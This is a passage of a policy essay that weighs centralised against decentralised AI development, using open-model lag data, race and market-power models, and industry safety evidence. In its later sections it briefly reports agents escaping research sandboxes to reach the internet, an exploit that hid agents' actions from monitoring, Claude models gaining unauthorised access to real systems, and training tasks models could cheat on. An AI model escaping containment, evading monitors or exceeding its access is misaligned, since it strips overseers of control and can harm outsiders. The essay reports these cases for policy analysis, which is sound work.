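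By then Anthropic's Fable 5 had already scored 60. The formula measures past delays, so it can't predict how long open models will take to reach that score, which a defender preparing for Fable 5's abilities to spread needs to know. Just after a big jump at the frontier, the measured gap can be short even if open models will take a long time to catch up.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a more careful estimate in May 2026, using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The time since that date averaged four months, up slightly from three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

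The estimated lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model can therefore count as caught up while its measured score is still lower, and noisier scores make the lag look shorter. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

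Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). On those scores it trailed by at least five months. But each score has a margin of error of several points, so the looser rule can treat Kimi K2.6 as level with later models.

### Why the figure depends on the test

Developers can train a model to do well on public benchmarks, and they choose which results to publish. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The table sets CAISI's estimate beside DeepSeek's own results and two from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

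| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Level with Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's tests in five fields | Level with GPT-5 | About 8 months |

CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it did not pick them to make V4 Pro look weak. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. We would expect this wider gap if DeepSeek had trained for the public tests, though V4 Pro might just be weaker at long programming tasks. Epoch AI also reports that open models tend to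 do worse on private benchmarks, so its four-month estimate is probably too low. AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open models, which creates a smaller bias in the other direction.

Distillation shortens the lag because a student model that learns from a teacher model's answers needs far less computing than one that learns from raw data. In its July reply, Anthropic credited distillation with bringing Chinese models "within a few months" of American ones, despite limits on the chips that China can buy. Amodei does not think distillation can produce a model that equals or beats its teacher. If he is right, followers who rely on it will always be somewhat behind. Distillation may also copy skills unevenly, and The Decoder suggested it as a possible reason why Chinese models trail in building cyberattacks. The teacher's safeguards may block such requests, which would leave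 the student few examples to learn from.

Companies also hold some models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI can score a model only if it has enough public results. If a developer uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, a lag counted from the release date is six months too short. This error matters most to people worried about the developers' own power.

### Readings from July to October 2026

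AISI's July analysis put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open models from January to September 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months. AISI warned that the narrower gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

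On 16 July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. It also ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking, at 40% lower cost.

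A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported different results for cyberattacks, from a joint test. In ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never reached the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

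Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. The lag is therefore about three months if a single success counts as catching up. If reliability counts, open models had not yet caught up, since Mythos Preview had succeeded more often from the start. The single success may matter more to an attacker who can try repeatedly, because ten independent attempts at a one-in-ten success rate give a 65% chance of at least one success. A defended network would probably notice the failures, though.

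Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. According to company figures reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 84.5% at detecting software flaws on the CyberGym benchmark, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. At exploiting flaws, measured by ExploitBench, it scored 54.4%, well behind Mythos 5's 78.0%. If independent tests confirm these results, the skill defenders need to find and patch flaws is spreading faster than the skill of building attacks, which would support the case for decentralizing. This difference may not last, because GLM-5.3 improved at both.

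Epoch AI has since reported two longer lags. In September, open models trailed closed ones by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. These results don't prove that the gap is widening, because the tests differ from AISI's.

The lag varied in older comparisons. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on the WeirdML benchmark. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, arrived only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Practical usefulness may also lag behind scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do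 many of the coding tasks that drive Anthropic's revenue.

### Having a model and having the computers to run it

A published model is free to copy, but training one and serving it to millions of people takes huge numbers of specialised chips. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei argued in a post on X in August 2026 that the need for computing power naturally concentrates economic power. He was answering critics who accused him of wanting AI in very few hands. He thought open models only partly solve the problem, because people still need computers to train and run them. He also thought his argument was very different from predicting that only one or a few companies would survive.

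David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". Sacks predicted that a regulator would create a queue of models awaiting approval, and accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would eliminate open-source competitors. In his reply, he addressed who should control AI and didn't dispute that computing power is concentrated. Both men could be right, since regulation could add to the existing concentration.

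Open-weight advocates have a better answer, that publishing weights separates the owner of the model from the owner of the computers. Customers of an open model can change hosts or buy their own machines instead of depending on one developer, and AISI lists as a benefit that no provider can alter or withdraw the model. Kahn notes that the UK government is assessing how much losing access to the best American models would harm Britain, partly because of the export controls on Fable 5. An open model would have protected users against such a loss of access. It would not protect them against a shortage of chips, which are sold by Nvidia, the publisher of the July letter in favour of open weights.

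The two camps' main worries, concentrated economic power and misuse, depend on computing power to very different degrees. Competing with Anthropic takes an enormous amount of it, while carrying out one attack takes little. AISI estimated that a long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at advertised prices. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. So a concentration of chips limits how far open weights spread economic power, but does little to limit misuse.

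Catching up also takes relatively little computing. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. GPT-5, which scored slightly higher five months earlier, took about 11 times as many, although Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. Concentrated computing power therefore seems to protect a lead of some months and the ability to serve many users, but not a permanent monopoly on any one capability.

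Even cheap models and plentiful chips might not spread power widely. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, revisit the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners fail because useful knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. In their model, a headquarters and two local managers decide who should own the assets. Let λ be how much coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α the share of that value the manager could get alone. If the manager's local knowledge can be transferred, central ownership creates more total value whenever:

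λ > 1 + 3α

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that AI will lead to larger firms and more concentrated industries. When knowledge is scattered among local managers, as Hayek described, central ownership doesn't work, however much value coordination adds. AI removes this obstacle by turning a shopkeeper's hunches into data that headquarters can store and copy. If managers could get half the value alone, coordination would still have to multiply the value by more than 2.5 to guarantee that central ownership works. The theory has some early supporting evidence, and it suggests that a free model could help a national chain more than a corner shop.

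### Training across many sites

Decentralizers hope that many people with small amounts of computing power could pool it to train a leading model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes this kind of decentralised training, in which a community contributes computers and no central body is in charge, from distributed training, in which one company coordinates several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

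Both use data parallelism, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data and periodically combines its changes with everyone else's. Traditionally the copies had to exchange updates almost constantly over very fast connections. Newer algorithms cut this communication, often by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet connections can be enough. Contributors on different continents trained the model INTELLECT-1 together, and their copies synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

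The evidence that distributed training will spread power is weak so far. By July 2025, startups had used it to train models of about 10 billion parameters, which were far smaller than leading systems and did worse on benchmarks than other models of similar size. The method reduces how much chips have to communicate, but a large model still needs just as many of them. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest computing companies to keep their lead, since they can adopt any improvement in the method and own more and better chips. Distributed training may even strengthen these companies by letting them draw electricity from several places.

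Decentralised training could weaken a regulator even if it never produces the best model. Some proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. A developer could split such a run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a small job. A fully decentralised network, which nobody had built by mid-2025, would have no obvious operator that a regulator could order to stop. Centralizers who intend to govern AI by watching large data centres therefore have reason to care about this technology.

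### One lag, two policies

Suppose that a closed model acquires a dangerous new skill, and that defenders need six months to prepare for it. If they start s months after the skill appears and the diffusion lag is L months, the time for which the skill is widely available before defences are ready is:

exposure = s + 6 − L, or zero if this is negative

| | 4-month lag | 24-month lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
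| Defenders start at once | 2 months of exposure | Ready 18 months early |
| Defenders start 3 months late | 5 months of exposure | Ready 15 months early |
| Defenders start at once and get 2 extra months | No exposure | Ready 20 months early |
| Time for which the leading developers alone have the skill | 4 months | 24 months |

With a four-month lag, a decentralizer can argue that licensing the leading developers is hardly worth it, because it concentrates power in a licensing body and the skill is available four months later anyway, probably without safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. A centralizer can reply that a short lag makes each month matter more. A three-month delay in starting defensive work more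 than doubles the time defenders are exposed, and two extra months of warning eliminate it. If a new skill of this kind appeared every six months, defenders who started at once would still be exposed a third of the time.

A 24-month lag reverses both arguments. Control would last, which favours centralizers, but defenders would have so much time that a few weeks of compulsory testing would help them little. Decentralizers' fear of concentrated power would become more serious, because a few companies or one government would have the capability to themselves for two years.

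Whether the extra two months are obtainable depends on why the lag is short. If followers catch up mainly by distilling released models, a developer can lengthen the lag by giving defenders early access and delaying public release, since followers can't distill a model they can't query. If followers catch up through their own research, delaying the release doesn't slow them down and only shortens the time the public can use the best model before a rival matches it. Researchers could test which explanation is right by comparing how quickly open models match widely available models and restricted ones. Kimi K3 is an ambiguous case. It repeated Mythos Preview's success on the network attack within about three months, although few people had access to Mythos Preview. However, GPT-5.5, which could also complete the attack, had been on sale since April.

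### Lags and concentrations that should move each side

The relevant lag is the one on unpublished tests of dangerous skills, compared with the time defence takes. If defence takes six months and the lag stays below three months for a year, centralizers should stop expecting national licensing to keep dangerous skills out of circulation, and should instead spend on defence or seek controls that also bind foreign developers. If the lag stays above 12 months for a year, decentralizers should stop arguing that controls are futile because everything spreads anyway. Those who mainly fear concentrated power could reasonably become more worried, and would need to argue for openness on that ground alone. These cut-offs are judgments, and they would need to be much longer if defence took three years. Current measurements of roughly four to eight months fall between them, where early access for defenders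 does the most good.

For computing power, a useful measure is where people run open models. If open models within six months of the frontier have been available for a year and the five largest owners of AI chips still handle more than 80% of those models' use, decentralizers should accept that publishing weights does little to spread power, and look to competition law or public computing instead. If smaller hosts and users' own machines handle more than half, centralizers can no longer dismiss open weights as a minor remedy for concentration.

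Decentralised training needs its own threshold. A community-trained model no more than 12 months behind the frontier should persuade centralizers that monitoring large data centres is no longer enough, and would weaken Amodei's claim that computing needs concentrate power. An estimate of how large a decentralised training run could get would show how close that threshold is, but Kryś and colleagues left this to future work.

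## Evidence from other industries on competition and safety spending

Centralizers say that competition leads AI companies to cut safety work to win, while decentralizers say that a developer without rivals has little reason to be careful because its customers have nowhere else to go. Economists have tested similar causal claims in banking, health care and aviation. Competition has tended to help where buyers could see quality and sellers could not compete on price. It has tended to hurt where it mainly reduced profits, or where buyers could see other things more easily than safety. The AI market is more like those where competition hurt, though two leading developers paused training in 2026 with rivals close behind them.

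### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the centralizers' claim mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

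A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A larger μ makes ability matter more compared with cutting corners. If μ is 2, a team that drops all its precautions closes half the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

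Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

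s = μ / (en), or 1 if that is larger than 1

More teams and more enmity both lower safety.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability. The strongest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to choose a safety level below s − Δ, so its payoff would be less than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety until these two payoffs are equal:

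s = Δ / e, again with a maximum of 1

If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster.

In the third case, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take more risk. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ = 2.

| Chance of disaster | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
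| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody knows any capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone knows them all | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Merging five teams into two lowers the risk in every row, which supports centralizing. Halving enmity also lowers the risk and doesn't require a merger. Knowing more about capabilities raises the risk, which surprised the researchers.

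Some of these patterns reverse with other parameter values. If μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak. Sharing information can also reduce the risk when enmity and μ are both low. If there are two teams, enmity is 0.25 and μ is 0.5, the risk is 73% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know each other's.

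In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams in effect didn't know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Public benchmarks have since moved the industry towards the bottom row, although companies still keep some of their best models private.

The model can't test the decentralizers' claim. Its teams have no customers, and the only downside of safety is that it slows them down, so a team without rivals would have no reason to choose anything less than total safety. A real company without rivals would still save money by doing less testing.

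### How careful a monopolist would be

In "Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation", a 1975 article in the *Bell Journal of Economics*, the economist Michael Spence worked out how much quality a monopolist supplies. A monopolist that charges everyone the same price has to set it low enough for the marginal customer, who is almost indifferent between buying and not buying. It will therefore improve quality only if that customer would pay enough for the improvement. But society gains whenever the improvement is worth more to customers as a whole than it costs, which depends on the average customer.

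Suppose that a safety feature costs $10 per customer. If the marginal customer values it at $5 and the average customer at $15, the monopolist leaves it out even though customers as a group would gain. If the marginal customer values it at $15 and the average customer at $5, the monopolist adds a feature that costs more than it is worth. In symbols, let P(x, q) be the price that the x-th customer would pay for quality q, and let C be total cost. Subscript q marks the effect of a small improvement in quality. At a given level of sales x:

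The monopolist improves quality while x × P_q(x, q) > C_q(x, q)

Customers as a whole gain while ∫₀ˣ P_q(v, q) dv > C_q(x, q)

A monopolist may supply too little quality or too much. For AI, the marginal customer is probably a casual user who cares less about safety than a bank or a hospital does, which suggests that a monopolist would supply too little safety. But AI companies already charge different customers different prices, and a monopolist could do the same, which would make the casual user's preferences matter less.

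Spence's comparison leaves out harm to people who aren't customers. If the same feature prevented $30 of harm to outsiders, it would be worth adding regardless of its value to customers. Both a monopolist and a company with rivals would ignore that benefit unless customers cared about outsiders or the law made the company pay for the harm.

### When customers can reward safety

Competition lets dissatisfied customers leave, but they can only punish carelessness they know about. Forethought hopes rivals will compete on safety, but expects this only if customers want safer systems "and can tell the difference".

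Even when customers learn about quality only later, a company may be careful because it fears losing their future business. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler developed this argument in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1981. In a simplified version, let k be what a company saves by skimping on safety, p the chance that customers find out, V the value of its future profits, and f the fraction of V that it loses if they do. Being careful pays if:

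p × f × V > k

Competition raises f because customers can go elsewhere, and lowers V because rivals push down prices. The table uses invented numbers to show that the net effect can be positive or negative.

| Company | Future profits (V) | Fraction lost (f) | Chance of discovery (p) | Care pays if it costs less than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rivals | $100 billion | 10% | 10% | $1 billion |
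| Rivals, healthy profits | $30 billion | 50% | 10% | $1.5 billion |
| Rivals, thin profits | $10 billion | 50% | 10% | $0.5 billion |
| Rivals, healthy profits, safety hard to see | $30 billion | 50% | 1% | $0.15 billion |

In a race, k also goes up, because a week saved on testing is worth more when a rival is a week behind. The evidence from other industries mostly concerns V and p.

### Banks and airlines with thinner profits

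Banking economists call V a bank's charter value, the worth of being allowed to stay in business. Michael Keeley argued in the *American Economic Review* in 1990 that growing competition had eroded the charter values of American banks and so encouraged them to take more risk. Deposit insurance made this worse, since insured depositors had little reason to monitor their bank. Keeley found that large bank holding companies with more market power held more capital (owners' money that absorbs losses) and paid lower interest on large deposits that were not fully insured, a sign that lenders thought them safer. This is only a correlation, and well-run banks might have had both more market power and more capital.

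In a 2022 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Mark Carlson, Sergio Correia and Stephan Luck studied something closer to an experiment. In the late nineteenth century, founding a national bank in an American town required $50,000 of capital if the town had up to 6,000 people, and $100,000 if it had slightly more. When a new census put a town above 6,000, its existing banks did not have to raise more capital, but they faced less threat of new competitors. Carlson and his co-authors compared banks in towns on either side of the threshold. Where entry was easier, banks lent more, took more risk and were more likely to fail. Federal deposit insurance did not yet exist, so it can't explain the result.

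Other findings favour competition. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló pointed out in the *Journal of Finance* in 2005 that banks with market power charge higher interest, and that borrowers who owe more may gamble on riskier projects. Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan studied American states that lifted their limits on bank branches at different times, and found that loan losses fell sharply after a state allowed statewide branching, apparently because better banks grew at the expense of worse ones. So competition can make an industry safer by selecting careful firms, even if it gives each firm less reason to be careful. This works only if careful firms win, which is more likely in banking because a bank eventually pays for many of its bad loans.

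Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine compared 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. Banking crises were less likely in countries where a few banks held most of the assets, but more likely in countries whose rules restricted competition. A market with few firms can therefore still be competitive. Three AI developers could compete harder than ten, and a licensing rule that kept out new developers might not reduce competition among the existing ones.

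The best-known study of aviation is about profitability more than competition. Nancy Rose followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and reported in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1990 that less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, especially among the smaller ones. An airline short of cash might postpone maintenance or hire less experienced crews. However, profits did not change at random, and bad management could make an airline both unprofitable and unsafe.

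Customers and investors don't seem to have punished airlines very hard for accidents. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in 1988 that a serious accident cost an airline about 1% of its market value on average, much less than it cost society, and caused little or no drop in demand. Yet accident rates kept falling after the United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, which brought in new competitors. The government kept regulating safety, so airlines competed on price but still had to meet minimum safety standards.

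### Hospitals with and without fixed prices

The strongest evidence for the decentralizers comes from hospitals. The economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly American heart attack patients for whom the government's Medicare programme set hospital prices. Sicker patients may travel to better hospitals, which would distort a simple comparison, so they predicted each patient's hospital from where the patient lived. In 1991, patients in the least competitive markets were 1.46 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the most competitive markets, a relative difference of about 4%.

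A reform in England provided a clearer test. In 2006 the National Health Service began letting patients choose their hospital for planned care, while the government fixed the prices hospitals received. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper compared hospitals in areas with many alternatives to those in areas with few, before and after the reform. They measured competition with an index of market concentration, which falls when patients spread across more hospitals. A 10% lower index was associated with a fall of about 3% in the death rate from heart attacks, and costs did not rise.

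Critics objected that people having heart attacks go to hospital by ambulance and don't choose which one. The economists replied that heart attack deaths reflect a hospital's general quality, which it has to improve to attract patients who do choose. This is plausible, but it means the study measured the benefit but not how it came about.

An earlier English reform had the opposite effect. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from public buyers, who could negotiate on price, and death rates for individual hospitals were not published until 1999. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found that hospitals facing more competition cut their waiting times, which buyers could see, but had higher death rates from heart attacks. The country, illness and public ownership were the same in both periods.

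The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Could sellers compete on price? | Could buyers see safety? | Who suffered from poor safety? | What more competition did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English hospitals after 2006 | No | Partly | Patients | Fewer deaths |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Yes | No | Patients | More deaths, shorter waits |
| Banks | Yes | Poorly | Owners, depositors, insurers and other banks | More failures in one test, lower loan losses in another |
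| Airlines | Yes, after 1978 | Crashes, but not maintenance | Passengers and crew | No visible rise in accidents, with safety rules in place |

In England, pricing and the visibility of quality changed at the same time, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. Fixed prices and visible quality probably reinforce each other. If sellers can't cut prices, they can compete only on quality, and patients can reward only the aspects of quality that they or their doctors notice.

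### Where AI fits

AI developers can win customers on price and speed without being safer. Customers also have difficulty seeing how safe a developer is. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said that it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. If specialists needed inside access to find the exploit, customers could hardly have avoided it by choosing another developer.

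The victims of AI incidents are also often outsiders. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. A careless hospital harms its own patients, some of whom can go elsewhere. A company that an AI agent breaks into may not be the developer's customer, in which case it can sue or complain publicly but has no business to take away. Neither camp's argument about customers helps much here, because a monopolist and a competitor would both give too little weight to harm to outsiders.

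The leading developers also have a reason to be careful because they have an enormous amount to lose. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports an expected value of more than $1 trillion, which is a very large V in the formula above. But much of that value depends on staying near the front, so slowing down could destroy it too. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that new models could develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

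The other feature is that the few leading developers watch each other closely. OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment in July prompted Anthropic to investigate its own models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the investigation found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A single project would have had no rival whose incidents it could learn from.

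### Anthropic's promise to pause and its lead over rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In a footnote, Anthropic allowed that it might lower the required safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because its own models would then add little risk. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went further and replaced the commitment itself with promises that depend on what rivals are doing:

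- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their safety.
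- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first promise resembles the formula s = Δ/e, in which the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. The second is more like the agreement to leave the race together that Armstrong and colleagues suggested. It becomes harder to trigger as the number of competitors grows, because it requires evidence about all of them. If each competitor independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, all of them would meet it 64% of the time with two competitors and 33% of the time with five.

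The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this has not happened yet, and that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, a point first made in an April revision.

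This supports the centralizers, since a company founded on concern about safety now says that rivals limit what it can promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant update. But a company that wanted to escape an expensive promise would also have reason to blame competitors, and the policy describes what Anthropic would do rather than what it has done. The clause about Anthropic's lead also has a high threshold, since "highly capable" means roughly that AI could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress.

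The policy suggests that Anthropic would be more careful with a big lead, but it does not show that a single developer would be more careful. A company with different managers might use the same lead to cut costs or to make itself impossible to catch.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 while competing with each other and with developers of open-weight models. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

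| Company | What it paused | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Changes to the environments it uses for reinforcement learning | About a month from April |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, with some environments still paused on 31 August |
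| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |

OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold and stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet until it had secured each workload. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". During the September pause, OpenAI had agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

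Anthropic told Axios that it used its summer pause to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Some of its most expensive measures came before any of the July disclosures. In April, it began a company-wide security effort, redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. It also flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as tasks that a model could cheat on.

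These actions disprove the claim that developers in a competitive market can never slow down. They are weaker evidence against the claim that competition reduces safety. The summer and September pauses followed incidents, most of which outsiders already knew about, so p in the formula was close to 1. We can't tell whether either company would have stopped for a danger that only its own staff could see. Anthropic's April effort is better evidence on this point, but protecting its models from theft is also in its own interest.

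The pauses were also short and partial. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, about a fifth of a four-month lead over open-weight developers. Anthropic was the second leading lab to reveal a pause (Nolan, 2026), so neither company lost as much ground to its main rival as it would have by stopping alone. We would expect two rivals to slow down at about the same time in a race to the top, but also if both had neglected the same safeguards for the same competitive reasons and then had similar accidents.

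Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed in its own decisions, and pacing across the field, which it says requires coordination between government and industry. The summer's pauses are examples of the first. Sharma and Monalisa, writing in the *Indian Express* about a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, argue that each company can think itself responsible "while the race as a whole remains irresponsible". The pauses don't disprove this, because the field can move too fast even if every company occasionally pauses.

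### Safety figures that would settle more

To compare safety spending under more and less competition, researchers would need at least three figures from each developer: the share of its computing power used for safety work, the number of days it tests each model before release, and the number of serious incidents per unit of use. They would also need to know how close the nearest rival was at the time.

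The developers have published only partial figures. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of the model use it monitors, but it didn't announce what share of its total use that covers. Anthropic gives the number of engineers it moved, but not how many product engineers it had or how long each team stayed. Both describe their pauses without giving the financial cost or when the next model would otherwise have been ready. Incidents matter more than spending figures, which can mislead because monitoring may get cheaper as it improves.

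The best available test would treat a rival's release as a natural experiment. Before each release, a developer would give an outside auditor its planned testing time. The auditor would then check whether the developer cut testing short when a rival unexpectedly launched a comparable model. Comparing actual testing times with the plans would reduce the number of releases needed, which matters because there are so few. Without the plans, if testing times varied by half their average, detecting a 25% cut would take about 64 releases with a surprise from a rival and 64 without, or more than six years of data at 20 major releases a year. With them, 10 or 11 of each kind would be enough if actual times usually stayed within about 20% of the plan.

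The thresholds in this table are judgments, as before.

| Test | Should move centralizers | Should move decentralizers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing time after a rival's surprise release | Falls by less than 5% against the plan | Falls by at least 25% |
| Customers after an auditor publishes incident rates | A developer with twice its rivals' rate loses at least 10% of its business customers within six months | It loses less than 2% |
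| Safety's share of computing power when a developer's lead grows beyond six months | Falls | Rises by at least a quarter |

The customer test copies what seems to have worked in English hospitals, where buyers had more information and sellers could not undercut each other. If customers responded, governments could get much of the benefit of competition by requiring audits, without changing the number of developers. If they didn't, decentralizers would need another reason to expect competing developers to protect outsiders, such as liability for damage.

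The last test is the closest anyone can come to observing a developer without rivals, but it is a weak substitute because a company with a six-month lead still expects to meet competitors, while a permanent single project would not. If the share of spending that went to safety rose with a long lead, decentralizers could fairly reply that the leader was careful because it could still lose.

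## Records of institutions that have controlled dangerous technologies

No single project has yet controlled advanced AI, but governments have held monopolies or strict licensing powers over other dangerous technologies, sometimes for decades. Both sides of the dispute can cite their records. Deaths in civil aviation fell greatly under strict central rules, while export controls failed to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands. The nuclear record looks good or bad depending on what one counts. The US government's first restriction of a leading AI model, in June 2026, lasted less than three weeks, and no public evidence shows that it prevented any harm.

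### What good performance would mean

"Performing well" can mean at least five things, and in principle an observer could count each of them:

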